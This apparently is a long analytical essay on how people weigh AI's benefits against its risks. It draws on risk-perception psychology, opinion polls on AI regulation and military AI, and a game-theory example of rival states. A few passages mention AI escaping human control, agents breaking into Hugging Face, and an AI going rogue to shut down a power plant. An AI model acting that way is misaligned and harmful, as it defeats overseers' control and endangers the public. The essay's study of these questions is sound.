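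Despite appearances, these results don't rule out the idea that benefits make things look safer. Both studies compared average ratings from separate groups, and averages can hide a link between how each person judges risk and benefit. Suppose half the public considers nuclear power useful and safe while the other half considers it useless and dangerous. The average ratings for risk and benefit will both be middling, although each person's two judgements are closely linked.

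Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, avoided this problem by having all 382 participants rate both the risks and the benefits of 24 activities and technologies, including newer worries such as fake news on the internet. They found a very strong inverse relation within individuals. The more beneficial a person thought something was, the less risky they thought it was.

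### Dread and unfamiliarity

Fischhoff and colleagues also wanted to know why some risks frighten people more than others that kill as many. They had participants rate each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether its risks were voluntary, new, controllable or likely to kill many people at once. The ratings were so correlated that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, captured most of the variation. A risk scores high on dread if people expect it to be catastrophic and fatal and feel gut-level fear of it. It scores high on unfamiliarity, which the researchers called unknown risk, if it is new, its harm is delayed, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well.

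In 1978 nuclear power stood out for both dread and unfamiliarity. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on unfamiliarity, but it still had the highest average rating for gut-level dread. Neither list included nuclear weapons. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) mapped 81 hazards and placed nuclear war at the far end of the dread scale but nearer the middle on unfamiliarity. Most people have a fairly clear idea of what a nuclear bomb does, in large part because of Hiroshima.

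AI was not on the lists from 1978 and 2013 either, so its position has to be inferred from the definitions. It should score high on unfamiliarity because it is new, even its developers poorly understand how it works, and some of the harms people fear would come years later. Its score for dread probably depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. A chatbot that helps with homework is unlikely to cause much gut-level fear, but an AI system that chooses whom to kill might cause a great deal.

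This gives a rival explanation for step 3. Nuclear weapons may seem more catastrophic than AI simply because people dread them more, regardless of AI's usefulness. Fox-Glassman and Weber's results fit this explanation, since dread and unfamiliarity together predicted perceived risk fairly well and adding perceived benefit did not improve the prediction. Things that scored higher on dread seemed riskier, while less familiar things seemed, if anything, safer. But the less familiar items on their list were mostly mild, such as food colouring and contraceptives, so the finding about unfamiliar things may not hold for something as powerful as AI.

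Some researchers doubt that the two dimensions explain much. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that novelty matters little to how people perceive risk, that researchers have measured dread badly, and that the model leaves most differences in perceived risk unexplained. *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed Americans' ratings of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine characteristics did not always group into dread and unfamiliarity. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found the two dimensions in their averaged data but only modest support for them in individual answers. Dread describes how the public as a whole reacts to nuclear weapons reasonably well, but it is a poorer guide to what any one person thinks.

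### The affect heuristic

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit depended on how a person felt about a technology overall. People tended to call a technology useful and safe if they liked it, and useless and dangerous if they disliked it. Psychologists call this shortcut of judging a thing by one's good or bad feeling about it, or affect, the affect heuristic.

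Someone hears that AI software helps doctors find cancers, and feels better about AI in general. Later a pollster asks them how dangerous AI is. The question is hard and they know little that bears on it, so they rely on their good feeling about AI and answer that it is not very dangerous. Their estimate of the danger has fallen even though they have learned nothing about AI's dangers.

Alhakami and Slovic's results had another possible explanation. When people rate a technology's risk, they may deliberately subtract its benefits and report what is left, which would produce the same inverse relation without involving feelings. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) used a time limit to try to tell the two explanations apart. They reasoned that people in a hurry have less opportunity to calculate and must rely more on feelings,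 so the relation should become stronger.

Researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, they checked whether students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.12 without the time limit and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks it went from 0.07 to −0.71. The difference was smaller when the researchers correlated each student's ratings across the whole list, with averages of −0.33 without the limit and −0.45 with it. With so few students, the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

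Their second experiment is more relevant to AI because it changed what people knew. The researchers asked 213 American students to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, gave them a short text about each, and asked them to rate all three again. Depending on the group, the texts said either that the risks were high or low, or that the benefits were high or low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

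Individual students were much less predictable than these averages suggest. The texts changed the judgement they were meant to change only about half the time. When they did, the other judgement moved in the predicted direction in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent.

### A larger replication

This finding has been reproduced in a larger study, which matters because many well-known findings from small psychology studies have not been. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same three technologies and texts. The table shows the average change in people's ratings of whichever the text did not mention, risk or benefit, on a scale from 1 to 10.

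| What the text described | Predicted effect | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Perceived benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Perceived benefit rises | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Perceived risk falls | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Perceived risk rises | −0.14 |

The third row is the one that supports step 3. People who read only about a technology's benefits then judged it less risky. But the change of 0.62 points is modest, and it came minutes after they read a text written to produce it. Years of daily contact with a helpful chatbot might have a larger effect, or people might get used to the benefits and stop noticing them. We can't tell which from this experiment.

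The prediction in the last row failed. Participants who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their rating of its benefits, but they did not judge it any riskier. Efendić and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may be too dull to change how people feel. They also suggest that people may sense how risk and benefit are related in the real world, where few things are both useless and very dangerous because governments tend to ban them.

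If the result carries over to AI and nuclear weapons, AI's usefulness may make it seem somewhat safer, but nuclear weapons' lack of everyday uses does not make them seem more dangerous. They seem dangerous for other reasons, such as the destruction they have already caused. The result also suggests that critics will not make people more afraid of AI by showing that its benefits are smaller than advertised. The first row suggests that a frightening incident would have more effect, because it would make AI seem both more dangerous and less useful.

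Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their replication nor the original study by Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings cause the effect, and that more deliberate reasoning could also explain it. For example, a reader who learns that federal inspectors work at every nuclear plant might infer that the industry is competently run, and so probably productive too. Some participants may also have treated "risky" and "beneficial" as just other words for "bad" and "good". For step 3, the mechanism matters less than the effect, which is that information about benefits lowered people's estimates of risk even though it contained nothing about risk.

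### How people judge AI

None of these experiments included AI. The most detailed evidence on how people weigh its risks and benefits comes from *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, chosen to match the country's adult population. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or be in ten years. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The table shows the average ratings for some of the scenarios, on a scale from −100 to +100.

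| In ten years, AI ... | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| determines warfare | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| drives cars independently | 36 | 22 | 4 |
| teaches students | 27 | 9 | −12 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 21 | 32 | 16 |
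| improves our health | 5 | 31 | 24 |

Scenarios that seemed more useful generally seemed less risky, with a correlation of −0.52. Brauner and colleagues describe this as a cognitive bias, but someone with perfect judgement would produce the same pattern, because criminal misuse really is more dangerous and less useful than better health. The differences between participants are better evidence of bias. Those who rated AI as more beneficial on average also rated it as less risky, with a correlation of −0.64. They had judged random selections from the same list, so differences between the scenarios cannot explain much of this correlation. Feelings about AI in general could explain it, as could sincere disagreement about what AI will be like.

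Perceived benefit also counted for more than perceived risk in a scenario's overall value. A scenario rated ten points higher for benefit was about seven points higher in overall value, while one rated ten points higher for risk was about five points lower. Together, the two ratings accounted for 96.5 percent of the variation in overall value between scenarios. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because asking whether something is useful is close to asking whether it is positive. A related study, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024), compared the public with AI experts and found that the experts gave risk even less weight relative to benefit.

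In an interview for *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025), Brauner said that developers or policymakers who want people to accept AI may do better to highlight its benefits than to reduce its risks. He called this finding controversial. It is also less certain than the replication's results, because the survey did not test the effect of telling people about AI's benefits. But if he is right, a company could persuade people to accept its products without making them safer.

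The survey also shows that benefits have not made AI seem safe to Germans. The average scenario scored 35 for risk and −5 for benefit, and even medical diagnosis scored above zero for risk. Many of the scenarios were plainly bad, which raised the average for risk and lowered the average for benefit, but few people who saw AI as harmless would have answered this way.

The answers about catastrophe are strange. Participants gave AI destroying humanity a lower risk score than AI deciding whom to hire and fire (58). They also rated AI that destroys humanity as more useful (−29) than AI that creates valuable works of art (−38). Some may have given extinction a lower risk score because they thought it unlikely, although across all the scenarios perceived likelihood had no clear relation to perceived risk. Ratings like these probably record quick reactions, as the researchers acknowledge, and are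 weak evidence of how catastrophic people think AI could be.

Results from China suggest that perceived benefit and perceived risk do not always move in opposite directions. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) used a national survey of 10,294 adults, interviewed at home in late 2024 and early 2025. The survey measured four kinds of trust in automated technology: a general readiness to trust it, and beliefs that it is competent, that it means well, and that it keeps to principles such as honesty. People who scored higher on any of the four saw more benefits in AI, but only those with a stronger belief that the technology means well saw less risk. People more ready to trust the technology in general saw slightly more risk, and the other two beliefs were not clearly linked to perceived risk.

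In China, people who knew more about AI saw more benefits and more risks, while in Germany, people who felt better prepared to use AI saw more benefits and fewer risks. The difference could be cultural or could come from how the surveys measured knowledge. The Chinese analysis also excluded more than a third of respondents for answering "do not know" to important questions, and the remaining 6,617 may have had more definite views than most people. Its questions about risk covered harms such as lost jobs, invaded privacy and biased algorithms. Even so, the analysis is good evidence that many people can trust a technology, enjoy its benefits and still worry about it.

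Step 3 is therefore plausible but largely untested. The replication makes it likely that AI's benefits reduce its perceived risk to some extent. But no one in these studies rated both AI and nuclear weapons on how catastrophic they seemed, and dread of nuclear weapons might explain most of any difference between the ratings.

### What a biased impression is worth

Suppose a woman who uses a chatbot every day puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent, but would have said 4 percent if she had never found AI useful. Her good feeling about AI halved her estimate, but either figure could be closer to the truth, because she may have made other mistakes in either direction. We can't tell whether AI is dangerous from people's comfort with it or from their bias towards thinking it safe. She should set the feeling aside and look for evidence of the danger itself, such as tests of what AI agents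 do when they have a chance to break rules.

This shortcut can be especially misleading for AI. It treats benefit as a sign of safety, but AI's benefits and dangers often come from the same abilities, as they did in the drug-design software that proposed nerve agents. A more capable model can usually do more good and, without better safeguards, more harm. Someone who is reassured by growing benefits may therefore worry less as the risk increases.

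The same bias can make people exaggerate the risks of technologies they dislike. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants scored the risk of death from nuclear power at 64 and from motor vehicles at 50, although road crashes kill more than a million people a year and nuclear power kills very few. They may have been thinking more of a possible disaster than of a normal year, which would be reasonable. But Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only its risk figures and did not know which technology the figures described. The name may have reminded the other participants of real problems that the figures left out, such as waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

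Many people dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. An illustrator who has lost work to image generators has good reason to resent AI, but her loss is not evidence about whether a future system could escape human control.

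## Whether people who see benefits in AI accept fewer limits on it

Step 4 of the argument is that people and states accept fewer limits on AI than on nuclear weapons. Researchers have studied whether members of the public who see more benefit in AI want fewer limits on it, but none of the studies below asked the same people about limits on nuclear weapons.

Most of the evidence is correlational. If people who find AI useful also oppose rules for it, AI's usefulness may have changed their minds. But they may have disliked regulation before they used a chatbot, or they may play up the benefits because they already want governments to leave AI alone. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who hears about the benefits.

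### Good and bad news about AI and energy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,142 Americans. One group read nothing. Some of the others read a short text of good news, saying that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent together with efficiency policies and low-carbon electricity. The rest read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each group's average answers differed from those of the group that read nothing.

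| Opinion | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| The government should subsidise AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 | −10.5 |

The good news made people much more optimistic about AI and the environment and much more supportive of subsidies, but it changed their views on regulation very little. Brodeur and colleagues say in their abstract that it lowered support for regulation, but the evidence for this 4-point fall is weak. If the text had no effect, a fall at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 percent of the time, above the usual threshold of 5 percent. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1. Support for stricter rules was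 also high to begin with, averaging 42 among people who had read nothing, so it would still be well above zero after a 4-point fall.

Bad news had a clearer effect on support for regulation. It also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, while good news did not make them noticeably more optimistic. Similarly, in Efendić and colleagues' replication, a text about high risk changed people's other judgements more than a text about high benefits did.

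The experiment is a narrow test of step 4 because its good news concerned the same harm that the regulation would address. Someone who learns that AI can save energy has less reason to want environmental rules for AI companies, whatever they feel about AI in general. The experiment did not test whether benefits in one field, such as medicine, make people less willing to impose limits against dangers in another, such as biological weapons, and the whole argument depends on that.

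### Support for military AI

The strongest correlation between perceived benefits and support for AI comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey on military AI. Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2026, questioning 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses differed in whether they involved killing and in how much people left to the AI.

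| Role of the AI | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Recommends an action during combat | Suggests safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack |
| Acts on its own | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

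In every country, people preferred the uses without lethal force and gave the lowest ratings to the weapon that kills on its own. Even so, the United Kingdom was the only country where that weapon's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale.

The best predictor of support for military AI was how much people thought AI would benefit society, for example by helping the economy grow or helping governments manage crises. Among people who were alike in their other measured attitudes, age, gender and education, each extra point of perceived benefit on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to use military force, was associated with only 0.17 more. Moral opposition to letting machines kill had almost no relation to support across the six uses taken together (−0.01), though people who held it were clearly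 less willing to accept the weapon that acts alone.

Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 more points of support for military AI. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Under the affect heuristic, people judge AI by one overall feeling, so those who see more danger in it should support its military use less. One possible reason for the result is that people who think AI is dangerous do not want to leave it to their country's rivals, much as the Soviet Union sped up its own bomb programme after Hiroshima. Another is that a high risk rating shows only that someone considers AI important, for good and ill. The survey data are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Some people also give high ratings to almost everything in a questionnaire, which could have raised the figures for both risk and benefit.

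Anyone who calls a military use of AI appropriate presumably opposes a ban on that use, so the survey supports step 4 for such bans. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards, because a person can approve of AI that identifies targets and still want a law that requires an officer to check each one. Opinion may also have changed since January, because the war with Iran and the strike on the school in Minab came the following month.

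### People who like AI and still want rules

In a survey conducted before ChatGPT's release, people gave different answers about using AI and regulating it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 about AI in general and about particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. For each, people said whether AI would benefit them and society, whether they supported its use, whether someone should manage it carefully, and whether the government should regulate it.

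People who expected more benefit from AI were much more likely to support using it. But how much benefit they expected had little relation to whether they wanted careful management or regulation, and this was generally true for each use. Some groups showed the opposite of what step 4 predicts. City dwellers and people with higher incomes saw more benefit for themselves and were more supportive of AI's use, but were also more likely to want regulation. Older and more conservative people saw less benefit and were warier of using AI, but also wanted less regulation. For them, a general distrust of government may have mattered more than their views on AI.

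O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 master's students who had just finished a course in AI, most of whom already worked in technology. On a five-point scale, the students' support for using AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, but their support for government regulation was nearly the same.

This is good evidence against a simple version of step 4, with some reservations. The analysis assumed that perceived benefit influences support, not the reverse. Few people will say that a new technology should be managed carelessly, so the question about management could reveal little disagreement. In 2021 most respondents had never talked to a capable chatbot, so they were judging benefits they had mostly heard about rather than experienced.

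More recent surveys avoid that last problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 Americans, which this University of Pennsylvania research centre commissioned in February and March 2026. Of those surveyed, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so at least 22 percent must have given both answers. The centre's detailed tables, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also show how the answers varied with people's own use of AI.

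| Used AI in the past month | Expect a positive effect on medical research | Say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Many times or almost every day | 72% | 60% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 52% | 70% |
| Never | 31% | 67% |

Frequent users were 41 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect medical benefits, but only 7 points less likely to want more regulation, a difference that could be due to chance. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center repeated the question about regulation in June and July, 63 percent of frequent users and 68 percent of all respondents said there was too little regulation. By then, 60 percent of frequent users also opposed new data centres in their area, even though data centres run the AI services they use.

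People's overall optimism about AI made a bigger difference than how often they used it. In the earlier survey, 83 percent of those who expected AI's effect on the United States to be very negative said there was too little regulation, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. Step 4 predicts this pattern. But the most optimistic group was only 7 percent of the sample, and 53 percent of it thought the amount of regulation was about right, so almost nobody in it thought there was too much. The question also measures opinion relative to existing rules, which were few in the United States, so someone who wants only light regulation could answer "too little".

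### Safety or innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested more precisely what kind of regulation people want. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks at work, in policing or in war, then chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating it. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put innovation or safety first, gave authority to governments or companies, and was national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers work out how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

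People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The proposals' other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in the workplace, policing and war, although AI's benefits differ greatly among these uses. The preference was stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally.

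The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that many people in India and China want economic growth from technology, which would fit step 4, but the experiment did not test that explanation. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs also favoured safety less strongly than others. Their views may influence policy out of proportion to their numbers, since most legislators and executives belong to this group.

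The experiment shows that most people who have just learned about AI's benefits still prefer rules that put safety first. But all the respondents read about both benefits and risks, so it is unknown how they would have chosen after reading about only one, and the benefits may still have influenced their choices.

### When polls name a price

American opponents of strict AI rules often warn that such rules would let China overtake the United States. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, which the polling company Change Research conducted and published as its own research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans supported regulation less than Democrats did, but more of them favoured it than opposed it. Voters still cared about the competition, since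 most respondents to an earlier survey by the same company wanted the United States to keep its lead and slow China down.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours mandatory safety rules, also paid for its own poll. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the poll's results from June 2026, when 1,007 likely voters had to choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
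|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban, which would have lasted until research proved more powerful systems safe, was 21 percent or 63 percent depending on the alternative offered. A campaigner could use one row of this table to argue that most Americans want to stop AI and another to argue that most do not. In a separate question with no alternative, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. This policy is somewhat different, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but that hardly explains the 61-point gap between 21 and 82 percent.

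The same thing happened with data centres. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 percent when the alternative was one with no rules specific to AI, but 38 percent when the alternative came with safety requirements and protection for jobs. The descriptions probably also helped the institute's preferred policy, since few voters want to oppose mandatory standards that would prevent people from making biological weapons with AI and prevent AI from evading human control. Support for oversight was still at least 59 percent in all eight ways the institute asked about it. In the question closest to step 4, 69 percent wanted the government to focus on reviewing AI's safety and 19 percent on AI's opportunities.

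For the university survey *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,519 Americans in October 2025, with funding from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the John Templeton Foundation and the Morgridge Institute for Research. About half disagreed that creating AI is wrong "regardless of the potential benefits", and 26.5 percent agreed. Respondents were almost evenly split on whether those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI, with 35.6 percent agreeing and 33.8 percent disagreeing. More people therefore rejected the claim that creating AI is wrong than accepted a duty to create it.

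In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested statements by Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen and others on almost 6,200 American voters, without naming the speakers. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, has campaigned to keep states free to regulate AI. 38 percent agreed with Altman's claim that AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science, and 18 percent disagreed. Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation divided voters more evenly, with 32 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children.

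The voters favoured major fines for dangerous failures, but not for every mistake. About 70 percent favoured them if an AI system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if one went rogue and shut down a power plant, but only 43 percent did if a chatbot gave a student wrong answers. People who wanted to keep a useful product and make it less dangerous would answer roughly this way.

### Which dangers persuade people

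Campaigners for stricter rules have looked for the warnings that work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure on AI policy. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity). Participants repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling.

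Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24. Because the method ranks messages against each other, even the lowest-ranked one might persuade many people. The wording of a single message could also lower the ranking of its whole theme, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. More importantly for step 4, Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether any message changed people's support for a limit.

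They think warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death, and partly because nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. They contrast these warnings with *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war that strongly affected its audience. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a reasonable explanation of why a demonstrated catastrophe might help win public support for limits, but the message test could not check it.

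Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to testing this. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a memo that names no sponsor, describes two rounds of sessions in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July the script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script instead described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

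The new story may well have made the difference, but Engagious had changed other things too. In the August script, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI was making people stupid with the claim that AI was dehumanising them. Focus groups are also too small and too carefully chosen to show what a whole country thinks.

More importantly for step 4, participants in the July sessions supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, an emergency off switch and tighter export controls on chips. If this is true more widely, people persuaded that AI is less dangerous than the bomb would still want such rules for other reasons, such as jobs, privacy and the safety of their children. Some conservative men worried that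 China would ignore any limits the United States set itself, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

Engagious also tested a script that promised great benefits from AI, and it did poorly. Participants did not believe its most dramatic claims about health, long life, food and the economy, or that AI would make an endlessly patient tutor for children. Promised benefits cannot weaken support for limits among people who do not expect them. The Annenberg surveys suggest that people do believe in some benefits, since most expect AI to help medical research. But in June and July only 29 percent expected it to be good for education and 12 percent for jobs.

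### Use, bans and safeguards

These findings are compatible if people distinguish between kinds of limits. Perceived benefits may make people more willing to use AI and less willing to ban it, while hardly affecting their support for safeguards. A ban would take away something they find useful, whereas an audit or a safety test would let them keep it and might improve it.

The evidence is strongest that people who see benefits in AI are more supportive of its use. Perceived benefit predicted support for using AI in 2021 and for military AI in 2026, and the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues showed that good news can increase support. After reading about energy savings, people wanted subsidies for AI-run heating, preferred AI-enabled thermostats and were also more inclined to pay for a chatbot.

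The evidence on safeguards is mostly correlational. Frequent users of AI want regulation almost as much as non-users do, and in 2021 seeing benefits in AI barely predicted support for regulating it. The only experiment covered here that varied the benefits people read about found a small drop, possibly due to chance, in support for one kind of regulation.

The evidence that seeing benefits in AI reduces support for bans is even weaker. Most American voters choose mandatory standards over a ban, but they may do so because they think a ban would fail or because standards sound more moderate. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It uses a 2023 national American survey with separate questions about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. People who trusted AI and the companies that make it were less supportive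 of restrictions, while people who saw more risk were more supportive of both slowing AI and banning it. But trusting AI is not the same as finding it useful, and these results are also correlations.

A better experiment would tell a random half of the participants about a benefit AI has already brought, such as helping Swedish radiologists find more cancers, and then ask everyone about audits, a pause and a ban. If the explanation is right, the news should reduce support for a ban much more than support for audits. Asking separately about a ban on superintelligence would also help. Nobody uses superintelligence yet, so the 82 percent who would make companies wait until they can demonstrate control may think they would lose nothing.

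Support for safeguards might also fall if people experienced their drawbacks. Most of these polls described rules that had no drawbacks for the respondent. The main exception is the China question, but the drawback it named would affect the country, not the respondent directly. A voter who likes the idea of safety tests may feel differently when a chatbot doubles in price or refuses to answer a question about her own illness.

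People can also agree with a limit in a poll without caring much about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Concern has probably grown since then. Toscano and Stone found that candidates of either party could gain votes by promising to make AI companies liable for harm to children, though people are poor judges of what would change their vote. But as long as most voters care more about other things, politicians risk little by ignoring their views on AI, and companies and officials will have more say over which limits become law.

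## Why governments and companies find AI harder to give up than weapons

Unlike people answering a poll, governments and companies have to worry about what a rival will do if they hold back. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a technology's usefulness changes their decision. Two equally strong countries can each build a new technology or hold back. Building lowers a country's score by 2 points. If only one country builds, it also gains a military advantage worth 3 points, and the other loses 3. If both build, neither gains an advantage.

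| What both governments believe | Both hold back: each gets | Both build: each gets | One builds alone: it gets | One builds alone: the other gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is only a weapon | 0 | −2 | +1 | −3 |
| It also brings growth and medicine worth 5 to each builder | 0 | +3 | +6 | −3 |
| Each builder also adds 4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that costs both countries 100 | 0 | −5 | +2 | −7 |
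| Each builder adds 8 percentage points | 0 | −13 | −2 | −11 |

If the technology is only a weapon, each country does better by building it, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up at −2. An agreement to hold back would leave each 2 points better off, so both have a reason to want one, though they would have to check on each other because a country that cheated would get +1.

AI's benefits for growth and medicine remove the two countries' reason to agree not to build it. Each now gets +3 if both build, so each would lose 3 points under an agreement, even if the other complied fully. Better inspections would not help, because neither government wants an agreement.

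If both governments believe that each builder adds 4 percentage points of risk, an agreement is again worth having. It saves each of them 5 points, though a government that cheated would still gain 2. If they believe each builder adds 8 percentage points, each should hold back even if the other does not. But both have to believe in the danger, because if only one does, the other sees an agreement as a loss of 3 points. Karl Mueller similarly argues in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can really do.

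The example leaves a lot out. Its countries can only build or not build, but a country that built AI and required a safety audit might lose only a tiny part of the 5 points. The example also treats each country as one person, although the companies that would lose most from a limit would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe.

### When the weapon was harder to give up

Nuclear history doesn't fit the idea that useful technologies are the hardest to give up. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the world has about 12,300 nuclear warheads and 436 working reactors. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022. Italy closed its last reactor in 1990 and Germany did so in 2023, but none of the five countries that had the bomb in 1968 has given it up. The United States, Russia, Britain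 and France have greatly reduced their arsenals since the 1980s, which does fit the idea, but China is rapidly expanding its own.

Germany and Italy were probably able to give up nuclear power because they could get electricity from other sources, while a government that relies on nuclear deterrence sees no replacement for it. A benefit makes a technology hard to give up only if nothing else can provide it. Radiologists can read mammograms without AI if there are enough of them, but there is no obvious substitute for much faster scientific research or for whatever military advantage the most capable systems bring.

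### What governments said and did in 2026

President Trump has talked more about beating China than about AI's everyday benefits. When reporters asked him in September whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that before a meeting with Xi Jinping later that month, he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, he called AI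 "almost completely good" and said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

These statements are consistent if Trump accepts only limits that would not help China catch up. But that argument is about rivalry, and a president could also use it to defend a technology that was only a weapon. Only "almost completely good" is an argument about AI's benefits. His government is also willing to restrict AI when the limits apply to China. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced American chips at data centres in five other countries.

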